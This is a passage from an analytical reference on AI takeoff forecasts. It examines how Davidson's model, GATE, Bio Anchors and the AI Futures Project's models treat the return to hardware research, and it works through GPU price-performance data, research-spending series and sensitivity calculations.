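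Hardware affects Davidson's overall probability mainly through timing, too. In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He combined an approximately 60% chance that AI able to replace human workers would cause it with an approximately 45% chance that AI able to do any remote job would arrive by 2080, then added a small allowance for other causes. He based 70% of the weight in his arrival estimate on Cotra's Bio Anchors framework, which uses its fixed trend for chips to estimate when the necessary computation will become affordable.

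## Forecasts that keep hardware progress on a fixed trend

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when developers could afford it. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra's median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. *AI Futures Model* introduces a newer model from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

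Cotra's date depends partly on the price of computation. Cotra assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles about every two and a half years until it nears a maximum, regardless of spending on chip research. This is growth of about 32% from one year to the next, or about 28% a year with continuous compounding, which is the same as Davidson's figure for GPUs and almost the same as GATE's starting rate. The three therefore have similar rates of chip improvement now, but differ on what would happen if research sped up. With a return of 5.2, Davidson's equation produces Cotra's trend when cumulative research spending grows at a little over 5% a year, roughly as it has since 2008.

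Epoch AI later built an interactive forecast along similar lines, which extrapolates algorithmic progress, investment and hardware efficiency and lets users adjust each one. Extrapolation is a reasonable way to estimate when a given amount of computation will become affordable, as long as the researchers are human and their number grows steadily.

### What a fixed trend includes

On a fixed trend, extra research has no effect on chips, but chips still get better every year. Epoch AI has split the growth of training computation, which rose about 4.2-fold a year, into its causes. Chips became 1.41 times as fast each year, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Anyone who extrapolates training computation is therefore already counting on much faster chips. They account for about a quarter of the combined growth, by a calculation made for this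 report. (The 1.41 refers to speed per chip, which isn't the same as FLOP per dollar, since newer chips can cost more.)

A hardware trend is fixed if the forecaster sets it in advance and nothing that AI does inside the model can change it. Its growth rate can still vary over time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the world's AI computation growing 2.25-fold a year through December 2027 and the leading company's share growing 1.5-fold a year, so that company's computation grows about 3.4-fold a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training computation to slow.

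### Software-only takeoff models

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the strictest version of a fixed trend, holding training computation constant. It starts in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best human coder faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It then estimates how long it would take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

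Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need with the same chips. Their median estimates are 4 years to build an AI equal to the best human researcher, 19 more to build one vastly better, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work at each stage, starting at 5 times and rising to 2,000 times. With these speedups, the 118 years of human research would take about one year. They focus on software because they think it has a stronger feedback loop than hardware, given how long new chip designs take to produce at scale.

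Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden also leave out growth in computation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). AI Futures Project describes their work as being about AI getting faster at improving its own capabilities without additional computation. Davidson and Houlden estimate the return to software research mainly from trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance. Constant computation is part of the question they ask, not a prediction that chip supply will stop growing.

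In the AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, the leading AI company's supply of computation grows along a projected path. The company uses it to train models and run experiments. AI can speed up software research by writing code and improving "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results), but it can't increase the supply of chips, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

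Allowing computation to grow changed the forecast even without a hardware feedback loop. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The newer model gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs, and AI Futures Project attributes this to the growing supply of computation. Very slow takeoffs become less likely because a company whose software research has stalled can still make progress by getting more chips.

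Updates during 2026 kept this treatment of hardware. The changes in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concern coding benchmarks, the help AI gives to programmers and a few takeoff parameters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add the time needed to train a new AI system before a software improvement takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They say that their forecasting model still doesn't account for automated hardware research. They also hadn't revised the projected inputs since December 2025, although Halstead had come to expect more investment in AI.

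### Why better chips may come too late

If takeoff is short enough, a model can leave out the hardware return with very little loss of accuracy. Davidson assumes in his simulation that a new chip design takes a year on average to reach the market, and Forethought expects that making enough of the new chips to matter would take many more months. If takeoff lasted about one year, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's median, and AI finished a chip design twice as good as today's on the first day, the first of these chips would go on sale at around the time superintelligence arrived.

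The latest forecasts strengthen this argument. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, from which they infer that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. They apply this to the existing model by keeping only the simulations that match it, so computation still follows a path set in advance. They also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if software can accelerate alone. If takeoff began and ended in 2027, engineers would have finished designing nearly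 all the available chips before it started.

A surge in human chip research wouldn't change this. With Davidson's return of 5.2, if spending growth jumped from 5% to 17% a year, chips would be only about 2% better after one year and 7% better after two than without the jump. These figures, calculated for this report, use the same assumptions as the earlier table on the lag in cumulative research. They leave out manufacturing delays, which would make the effect smaller.

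Over such a short period, uncertainty about how many chips companies will buy matters much more than uncertainty about r. AI 2027 projects that the world's AI computation will grow 2.25-fold a year, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Over two years, the higher rate yields more than twice as much computation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, growth in the total would eventually settle at 2.5-fold a year too. For a two-year forecast, data on chip orders and company budgets would be more useful than a better estimate of r.

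Forecasts without a hardware response can also predict very powerful AI, on a somewhat longer timescale. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If computation and algorithmic progress keep growing at current rates, the model's median forecast has AI doing more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035. The model produces these results without a hardware feedback loop, which could bring the dates forward. Similarly, in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI.

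### If software progress stalls

The argument from delays works only if software research can keep takeoff short. AI Futures Project's December 2025 results leave a lot of doubt about that. With Lifland's median parameters, if better research taste were the only source of progress after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in only 38% of the simulations. In some of the others, the acceleration fades and the company needs more computation to reach superintelligence.

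If the first doubling took three months and each later one took 20% longer than the last, ten doublings would take about six and a half years, by this report's calculation. Growing computation and better coding would shorten that, but would still leave time for new chip designs to go into production and for factories to expand. A fixed hardware trend would then leave out an important part of the feedback.

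AI Futures Project accepts this criticism. It says that its model gives too low a probability to takeoffs of less than ten years because computation doesn't respond to automated hardware research, automated chip production or a more automated economy. Lifland therefore adjusts the results by hand:

| Time from full coding automation to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's adjusted view |
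|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment mostly affects takeoffs that last longer than a year. Among those, the share that finish within three years rises from 23% to 43%, by this report's calculation. This is partly because of hardware and partly because Lifland expects AI to shift research towards questions that need fewer experiments. He thinks that even a year might be enough for automated hardware research and production to make a substantial difference. This is more optimistic than Davidson's average delay of a year before a new design reaches the market.

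Halstead makes a cruder correction in the August 2026 update. He gives each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Takeoff here means the period from full coding automation to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Simulations that finish within two years are unchanged, while those that take longer than five years have a 50% chance of being cut to five years or less. Halstead says a proper account of automated hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

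Both adjustments estimate the effect of the missing hardware response by judgement. This may be sensible, given how uncertain the return is. But each judgement combines chip research and chip production, and Lifland's also includes changes in software research, so nobody can work out what value of r either implies or correct them when better data on chips appear.

The time available for new chips to affect takeoff also depends on how the start of takeoff is defined. Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, whereas AI Futures Project measures it from full automation of coding. AI may do much chip research before it can replace every programmer at an AI company. A chip designed in that earlier period could reach data centres in time for the last stage of takeoff, even if that stage took only a year.

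### If experiments are short of computation

Software research uses chips too, because researchers have to train and test models to find out which ideas work. If computation for these experiments runs short, a large supply of AI researchers may add little. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this idea to its limit by modeling experimental computation as the input that produces better algorithms. In such a model, better chips contribute in two ways, by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

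Davidson considers a shortage of computation the best objection to a software explosion. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he replies that thinking can probably replace computation more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. For example, a more skilled researcher might learn as much from a smaller experiment. He concludes that the shortage has a good chance of not slowing a software explosion until its late stages. But progress in those stages could depend on new chips, especially if the shortage had made takeoff longer.

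In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal to slow AI down, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example of a company's current use, this research takes 64% of computation, so the limit would cut it to roughly a quarter of its current level. If such a large cut would cause only a year's delay, software research can adapt fairly well to scarce computation. But Davidson expects a new chip design to take about a year to reach the market, so better chips could arrive during the delay.

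## How strong the shared evidence is

Davidson, GATE and Forethought all start from a hardware return of about 5. Their agreement is weak evidence that 5 is right, because they all rely on the same measurement of how fast chip research has grown.

### One research series

The shared measurement comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Davidson's 2021 growth analysis took its hardware return of 5 from that paper. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* kept the paper's spending data but replaced chip density with FLOP per dollar, which gave 5.2. *GATE* starts from that 5.2, and Forethought's note starts from the "about 5" in Davidson's earlier report. The 2026 model of linked research fields, which Davidson co-wrote, probably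 doesn't contain a new measurement of chip research either.

There is only one estimate of how fast chip research has grown. Forecasters have compared it with three measures of chip progress: transistor counts, a few prices from Bio Anchors, and Epoch AI's data on GPUs.

The estimates of 5 and 5.2 are close partly by luck, since they use different outputs, inputs and periods and could easily have differed more. The estimate of 5 comes from comparing transistor counts with the number of researchers working each year since 1971. The estimate of 5.2 comes from comparing the FLOP per dollar of GPUs since 2006 with cumulative research spending in real dollars.

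Davidson estimates a return of 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018. Most of the gap is a change in the return over time, so the range is not a margin of error. Davidson calculated the growth of FLOP per dollar in each period from only two values, one at the start and one at the end. A line always fits two points perfectly, so they give no basis for a statistical confidence interval.

Epoch AI estimates that GPU price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Dividing the annual growth rates implied by that interval by Davidson's 5.4% growth in cumulative research gives a return of 4.7 to 5.7, according to a calculation made for this reference. This range reflects only the uncertainty in fitting a straight line to the GPU data, not any error in the research series.

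### Which research counts

In a 2017 working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe how they built that series. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. Companies like Samsung and IBM also do research on many other things, so they had to decide how much of the spending to count. Their "narrow" treatment multiplies each firm's spending by the share of its patents that fall in the semiconductor class. Their "broad" treatment counts everything that specialised chip firms spend and uses patents only to divide up conglomerates' spending.

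The choice makes a large difference. The last column below, calculated for this reference, shows the 35% yearly growth rate of transistor counts divided by the growth rate of research.

| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Yearly growth | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
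| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel row isn't a serious alternative for the industry, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and the growth in that row mostly reflects the rise of one company. Without that row, the return still ranges from 4.6 to 7.3 depending on the counting rule, which is about as wide as the range between Davidson's periods.

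None of this matters much for the question Bloom and colleagues asked, which was whether a constant number of researchers can keep up a constant rate of progress. An 8-fold rise in research rules that out as firmly as a 26-fold rise. Nintil, a blog that reworked their chip data, was initially sceptical but came to agree that no plausible choice of firms would make research productivity constant. A takeoff model, however, needs the ratio itself, which the same data determine much less precisely.

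Davidson uses a version of the series labelled "PatentNarrow (include equipment)", which appears to follow the narrow treatment. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in 1970 to 8% by 2010, so the narrow treatment excludes more than nine-tenths of Intel's research in 2010. Much of the excluded research may have nothing to do with chips. But patents on processor design mostly belong to other classes, and much of the recent progress in GPUs has come from design, so the narrow treatment suits a study of transistor density better than a study of FLOP per dollar.

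If the missing design research grew faster than the rest, Davidson's returns are too high. The baseline series grows two percentage points a year faster than the narrow one. Adding two points to Davidson's growth rate for 1970–2018 would lower the return for that period from 6.7 to about 5.4.

Nintil also questions the mix of firms in the data and the absence of Nvidia. Intel spends far more than any other company in the data, and the list combines a chip manufacturer such as TSMC with companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which may never have led in transistor density. Intel's research budget rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors then improved about sixfold on a common speed test while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. Some of the growth in spending may therefore reflect Intel doing worse rather than research problems getting harder. However,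 AMD was catching up and benefited from research at TSMC, which makes its chips.

### Dollars or researchers

Bloom and colleagues convert spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Davidson adjusts spending only for general inflation.

Nintil applies both methods to TSMC and the equipment makers, whose combined spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. Dividing by wages reduces the rise to 8.1-fold. Nintil gets 8.3-fold after adjusting for inflation and concludes that the choice of method makes no difference. But the inflation figure it cites, 55.5% over the whole period, gives a rise of about tenfold, so the two methods differ by roughly one percentage point of growth a year.

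A difference of one percentage point matters little when research grows by over 10% a year, as it did for these firms. It matters more at the 5.4% growth rate in Davidson's GPU estimate, where it would raise the return to 6.4 for each doubling of researchers.

Another problem is that research outside the chip industry, such as in materials science, can improve chips without appearing in any chip firm's budget. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers make chip research look more productive, so they can't explain why its productivity fell. They do make the return too high for a forecast in which AI speeds up only the chip industry's own research. If a quarter of the progress in GPUs came from outside the industry, the return on the industry's own research would be 3.9, by this reference's calculation.

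### Nvidia or the whole industry

Nvidia's research spending grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. Dividing the 28% growth in GPU price-performance by 14% gives a return of 2, compared with 5.2 for the whole industry. Nvidia's true figure might be lower, because the company was 12 years old in 2005 and its cumulative research probably grew faster than its annual spending.

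A return of 2 overstates what Nvidia's own research achieved, because its GPUs also depend on research at TSMC, ASML and the companies that supply the memory. If TSMC had stopped doing research in 2005, Nvidia's designers could not have achieved the same gains with the same budget. The industry-wide figure understates the return, because it includes research on phone chips, sensors and other products that did little for GPUs.

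A weighted average of the two growth rates is probably closer to the truth. Let w be the weight of design research in GPU progress, and let research on everything else have the remaining weight. If design research grew at Nvidia's 14% and the rest grew at 5.4%, then

growth of research input = w × 14% + (1 − w) × 5.4%

If the weight w is 25%, research input grew 7.6% a year and the return is 3.7. The return falls to 2.9 if w is 50% and to 2.4 if w is 75%. The weight is hard to measure because a new design often depends on a new manufacturing process.

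These returns apply if AI speeds up every kind of chip research. If it speeds up only design, the return is multiplied by w, which gives about 1.4 when w is 50%. That is close to the 1.43 required for Davidson's loop once equipment is counted. Design uses less equipment than manufacturing research does, so the required return may be lower. Still, an AI that took over design alone would have a much smaller margin than you would expect from the 5.2.

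Davidson also considers a broader category, computing and electronics as a whole, on which the world spends about $400 billion a year. The argument for using it is that chip research depends on progress in these fields in the long run. Starting from $400 billion, spending could grow only about sixfold before reaching the model's cap. At 17% growth a year, that would take 11 years instead of about 20.

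Davidson suggests that a small bucket fits short periods, when engineers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and a large one fits long periods, when they may need to invent new kinds of computer. The model might therefore underestimate progress in the short term and overestimate it later.

Any bucket can reproduce past progress, as long as the return and the growth of spending refer to the same research. Taking them from different buckets leads to large errors. For example, Nvidia's research spending grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, and multiplying that by the industry's return of 5.2 would predict that FLOP per dollar grows 99% a year. The choice of bucket matters once AI takes over the research, because the growth of research input then depends on the return.

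### Prices and peak speeds

Epoch AI built its GPU dataset by merging two older ones. It removed duplicates and every model from before 2006, when GPUs couldn't yet do general-purpose computing, which left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released up to 2021. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each chip's speed per dollar and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Davidson's 28% comes from this result. Epoch AI released its code but could not publish the data.

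The trend depends on which GPUs are included. For 26 GPU models commonly used in machine learning, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, which would imply a return of 6.2. For the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years, which would imply a return of 4.4. Epoch AI prefers the overall trend, partly because AI developers may have moved to better GPUs over time. An argument for the slower trend is that a return to research should describe how fast the best available product improves.

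All these figures use peak speed, the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait for data. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that AI training typically achieves 20% to 70% of the peak, and common supercomputing tasks 5% to 20%. Because the calculation uses only growth rates, this gap would make the estimated return too high only if it widened over time.

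Slow growth in memory bandwidth is a reason to expect the gap to widen. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that across 102 Nvidia GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew 40.8% a year, but memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8%. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its main memory, and generating text with a large language model often depends more on it than on arithmetic. For such work, chips have improved far more slowly than their peak speeds suggest. Developers can partly compensate by storing numbers in fewer bits or by answering many users at once, so that chips do more arithmetic for each byte they move.

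Tests on real software give a similar result for ordinary processors. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) used standard benchmarks based on real applications and found that processors became about 100 times faster between 2000 and 2023. That is about 20% a year, compared with 35% for a doubling every two years. After adjusting for price, they also found that the cost of computing had fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

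Lower numerical precision has the opposite effect on the estimates. A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer digits, and this works well for AI. Epoch AI found that tensor cores, which are specialised 16-bit units, are on average about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. Its 32-bit data on 470 GPUs don't include this gain, so they understate past hardware progress for AI.

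The speed-up from using fewer bits per number can't continue indefinitely. Each halving, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, roughly doubles the speed, and two more would leave a single bit. Nvidia has advertised a 1,000-fold speed-up in eight years by comparing 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject that comparison as a basis for forecasts. They also note that Nvidia has given up some 64-bit capability to make room for less precise arithmetic. This makes a chip better for AI but worse for some scientific work, so not all of the gain for AI reflects better technology.

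Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia typically announces no official price for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis. The prices they did find rose 14.8% a year, and some of that rise may be profit.

In Davidson's model, price increases that come from higher profits hide technical progress. Suppose production costs fell from half of a GPU's price in 2007 to a quarter in 2025. FLOP per dollar of production cost would have grown about 4 percentage points a year faster than FLOP per dollar of price, and the return to hardware research would be about 0.7 higher.

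### The estimate with data to 2025

The newer GPU data allow a fresh estimate after two conversions. Davidson uses continuously compounded growth rates, so an annual rate of 40.8% becomes 34.2%, and the 31.3% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for 32-bit arithmetic becomes 27.2%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use prices unadjusted for inflation. Adjusting for assumed inflation of 2.4% a year raises the two growth rates to 36.6% and 29.6% for FLOP per real dollar. The same conversions give 9.9% for memory bandwidth. A later Epoch AI database, which they cite for comparison, shows price-performance rising 30% a year, or 26.2% with continuous compounding.

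The growth of research is harder to estimate, because Davidson's company figures stop in 2021. However, spending since then has little effect on the average growth rate of cumulative research across the industry. If cumulative research grew 5.4% a year until 2021 and annual spending then grew 5% a year until 2025, the average for 2007–2025 stays at 5.4%. The average rises to 5.7% if spending grew 15% a year after 2021, and to about 6.2% if it grew 30% a year. The table uses 5.5%.

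For Nvidia, the table uses the average spending growth of 14% a year from 2005–2021. If the company's spending continued to grow at 19% after 2021, the average would be 15%, and the values in the last column would be slightly lower. The middle column gives design research and all other chip research equal weight, so research input grows 9.75% a year. All the returns in the table are this reference's own calculations.

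| Measure of progress, per real dollar | Yearly growth | Return, whole industry (5.5%) | Return, equal weights (9.75%) | Return, Nvidia alone (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 36.6% | 6.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 29.6% | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Later Epoch AI database | 26.2% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Memory bandwidth, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 9.9% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

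For arithmetic per dollar, the return on hardware research is between about 2 and 7. Newer GPU data don't overturn Davidson's estimate, since they still give 5.4 when the calculation uses 32-bit arithmetic and industry-wide research. Changing which research is counted affects the estimate more than adding four more years of chip data.

Both ends of the range, 2 and 6.7, are hard to defend. A return of 2 assumes that Nvidia's suppliers contributed nothing beyond what Nvidia's own research budget captures. A return of 6.7 includes the gain from moving to 16-bit tensor cores. If that move produced the eightfold gain that Epoch AI measured, it accounts for about 11.6 percentage points of annual growth over 18 years, and the return without it is about 4.6. Values between 3 and 5.5 seem most plausible, so Davidson's 5.2 is near the top. This narrower range is a judgement about which assumptions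 are reasonable, so it isn't a confidence interval either.

The memory row is much less favourable to a hardware feedback loop. If the number of AI researchers that can be run per dollar depends on memory bandwidth, the return is 1.8 at best and could be below the acceleration threshold of 1. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because chip designers have put most of their effort into arithmetic and might shift it towards memory if memory became the main constraint. Even so, a model that counts only arithmetic would leave out the memory constraint.

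The future return could also differ from all of these. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPUs will keep improving at the rates they measured, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions, such as lower precision and joining several pieces of silicon into one large GPU.

### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful addition would be a breakdown of research spending by purpose. Companies report a total in their accounts, but Davidson could not tell how much of even Nvidia's research spending, about $4 billion in 2021, went into AI chips. Separate series for GPU design, manufacturing processes, equipment and memory, all adjusted for pay in the same way, would show how fast each kind of research has grown. Weighting them by their contribution to GPU progress would still require evidence from engineers or from individual generations of chips.

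On the output side, researchers could run the same AI tasks on every generation of GPU and divide the results by what customers actually paid. Del Sozzo and colleagues plan further work with real benchmarks. Estimates of production costs would help separate better technology from changes in profit.

A sudden rise in research spending would provide the best test, because steady growth can't show how quickly progress responds to extra effort. If industry-wide spending grew 15% a year for four years, cumulative research would be growing about 7.7% a year by the end, up from 5.5%. With a return of 5.2 and no duplication of research, FLOP per dollar would then grow about 40% a year, compared with 29% before. Detecting that change would take more precise data than Epoch AI's study of 26 machine-learning GPUs, where the 95% confidence interval for yearly growth runs from 22% to 45% and includes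 both figures.

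## How much takeoff speed depends on the return

In a takeoff that lasts a few years, changing the hardware research return affects the forecast only modestly. The forecast depends much more on the amount of computation that developers still need and on λ, the exponent that sets how much a sudden rise in research speeds up progress. The return becomes important if takeoff lasts a decade or more, or if software research turns out to be weak.

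### What the published tests vary

The broadest published test is a Monte Carlo analysis of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain parameter. The website's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years and a mean of 5.1 years. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. These figures exclude runs in which AI can't automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, presumably from a different version of the analysis.

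These runs vary the hardware return along with everything else, so the spread doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the return. Davidson's explanation, in the summary for Open Philanthropy, is mainly about the compute gap. This is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, with anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible. Takeoffs of less than a year mostly happen when the gap is small and developers can cross much of it by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run.

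The total amount of computation needed for full automation also affects takeoff in two ways that don't depend on how well chip research works. First, the compute gap can't be larger than the distance from today's biggest training run to the one that achieves full automation. Second, if the total is low, the biggest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers have more room to increase that share.

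Takeoff lasts about five years in Davidson's best-guess run, but the Monte Carlo median is about three. One year of the difference arises because low training requirements rule out large gaps, which reduces the median gap to about 2,000. The other year comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. *Takeoff speeds update* later cut the training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 operations. This and one other change to the model shortened the central period of automation from four years to two or three.

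*GATE* similarly says that the compute gap is the main influence on how quickly automation happens. Its guide to possible experiments suggests changing λ, φ and the hardware ceiling, and simulating stagnating hardware, but gives no takeoff lengths for these cases.

Epoch AI's website for Davidson's model also has a parameter importance analysis, which Epoch AI calls "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objects that Davidson's sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time and leaves the others at their default values. The results can mislead if the effect of one parameter depends on the values of others, so the reviewer also asks for tests of pairs of parameters. This is a serious concern for the hardware return, because its effect depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts and how fast software improves.

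### Changing only the return

Davidson's simplest published calculation allows a rough test. It includes only human investment and leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Developers have to increase the effective compute of their largest training run 10,000-fold. Using a larger share of the world's chips provides a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from world spending on computation, which grows at 22% a year, software, which improves at 31% a year (25% growth in cumulative research multiplied by a return of 1.25), and better chips.

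For chips, the calculation uses the assumptions of the earlier table on the lag in cumulative research, with spending growth rising from 5% to 17% when takeoff starts. After t years, cumulative research has grown by a factor of

1 + (0.05/0.17) × (e^(0.17t) − 1)

Raising this to the power r gives the improvement in FLOP per dollar. Takeoff ends when chips, software and spending together reach 1,000. With r = 5.2, this takes 7.5 years, which agrees with Davidson's rounded figure of eight. Chips become about 19 times better in that time, so they account for 1.3 of the four factors of ten in the compute gap.

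The next table changes one input at a time. All its results come from this simplified calculation and not from the Full Takeoff Model.

| Input | Low, central and high values | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware return | 3, 5.2, 7.1 | 9.0, 7.5, 6.6 |
| Software return | 0.8, 1.25, 5 | 8.4, 7.5, 3.8 |
| Compute gap | 100, 10,000, 100 million | 2.8, 7.5, 15.3 |
| Room to use a larger share of chips for training | 10-fold (central), 100-fold | 7.5, 5.2 |

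The last row stands in for training requirements, since lower requirements leave more room to increase the share of chips. Varying the compute gap across most of its range changes takeoff by more than twelve years, compared with a little over two years for varying the hardware return across most of its plausible range.

Even a two-year effect is probably too large, because at r = 3 this calculation starts with chips improving at 15% a year, much slower than they improve now. As the previous section explained, lower estimates of the return often come from measures of research that grew faster. If past research grew fast enough for each return to match the current improvement rate of 26% a year, and future spending still grows at 17%, takeoff lasts 7.9 years at r = 3 and 7.3 years at r = 7.1. If chips improve at a fixed 26% a year regardless of research, takeoff lasts 8.7 years.

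This happens because a model that already matches the present can be wrong only about what changes from now on, and growth in human research doesn't change much over seven or eight years. The return should matter more once AI does the research, but the simplified calculation leaves that out. Davidson's full simulation gives some idea of how much more it could matter. In its best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI automation and about five with it. AI's work on chips can explain only part of that seven-year difference, because its work on software and its effect on economic output also contribute.

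### A tenfold rise in research

The return is an especially poor predictor of what happens after a sudden jump in research. Suppose spending on chip research rises tenfold overnight and stays there. Davidson's formula for the whole economy implies that AI would raise output tenfold by taking over between 54% and 90% of tasks, depending on how many AI systems people run. The lower figure should be slightly smaller for research, because Davidson assumes bottlenecks are weaker in research than in the whole economy.

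The integrated law of motion from the first section gives the result. When research stays constant after the jump,

H(t)/H(0) = (1 + φ · g · 10^λ · t)^(1/φ)

Here g is the growth rate of FLOP per dollar before the jump, and t is the time in years. The calculation assumes no ceiling on progress and treats GATE's initial rate of 27.5% as continuously compounded.

With GATE's default exponents, λ is 0.14 and φ is 0.0769. Ten times as much research multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.14, or 1.38, which raises it from 27.5% to 38%. Over three years, φ × growth × time is 0.0769 × 0.38 × 3 = 0.088. Adding 1 and raising the result to the power 1/0.0769 = 13 gives about a threefold improvement.

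With the same φ but a λ of 0.4, the value before Epoch AI adjusted for the price of labour, the growth rate rises to 69%. The same steps give 0.0769 × 0.69 × 3 = 0.159, and 1.159 to the power 13 is about 7.

With Davidson's return of 5.2 but without his parallelisation penalty, λ = 1 and φ = 1/5.2 = 0.192. The growth rate rises tenfold to 275%, and 0.192 × 2.75 × 3 = 1.59. Adding 1 and raising the sum to the power 5.2 gives a 140-fold improvement over three years. Calculating from cumulative research gives the same result. A year's research initially adds 5.3% to the total. Ten times as much adds 53% of the original total each year, so after three years the total is 2.59 times as large.

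The table adds GATE's documentation and Davidson's best-guess λ of 0.7. Without the jump, chips would become about 2.2 times better in every row.

| Version | λ | φ | Return r | Years of today's research completed in three years | Improvement in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE technical paper | 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.0-fold |
| GATE documentation | 0.14 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.1-fold |
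| GATE with λ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.8-fold |
| Davidson | 0.7 | 0.135 | 5.2 | 15 | 27-fold |
| Davidson without the penalty | 1 | 0.192 | 5.2 | 30 | 140-fold |

Over three years, the predictions depend far more on λ than on the return, r. Four of the five versions have a return of 5.2, yet their predictions range from 3-fold to 140-fold. The predictions of the two versions with a λ of 0.14 are almost the same, although one return is nearly three times the other.

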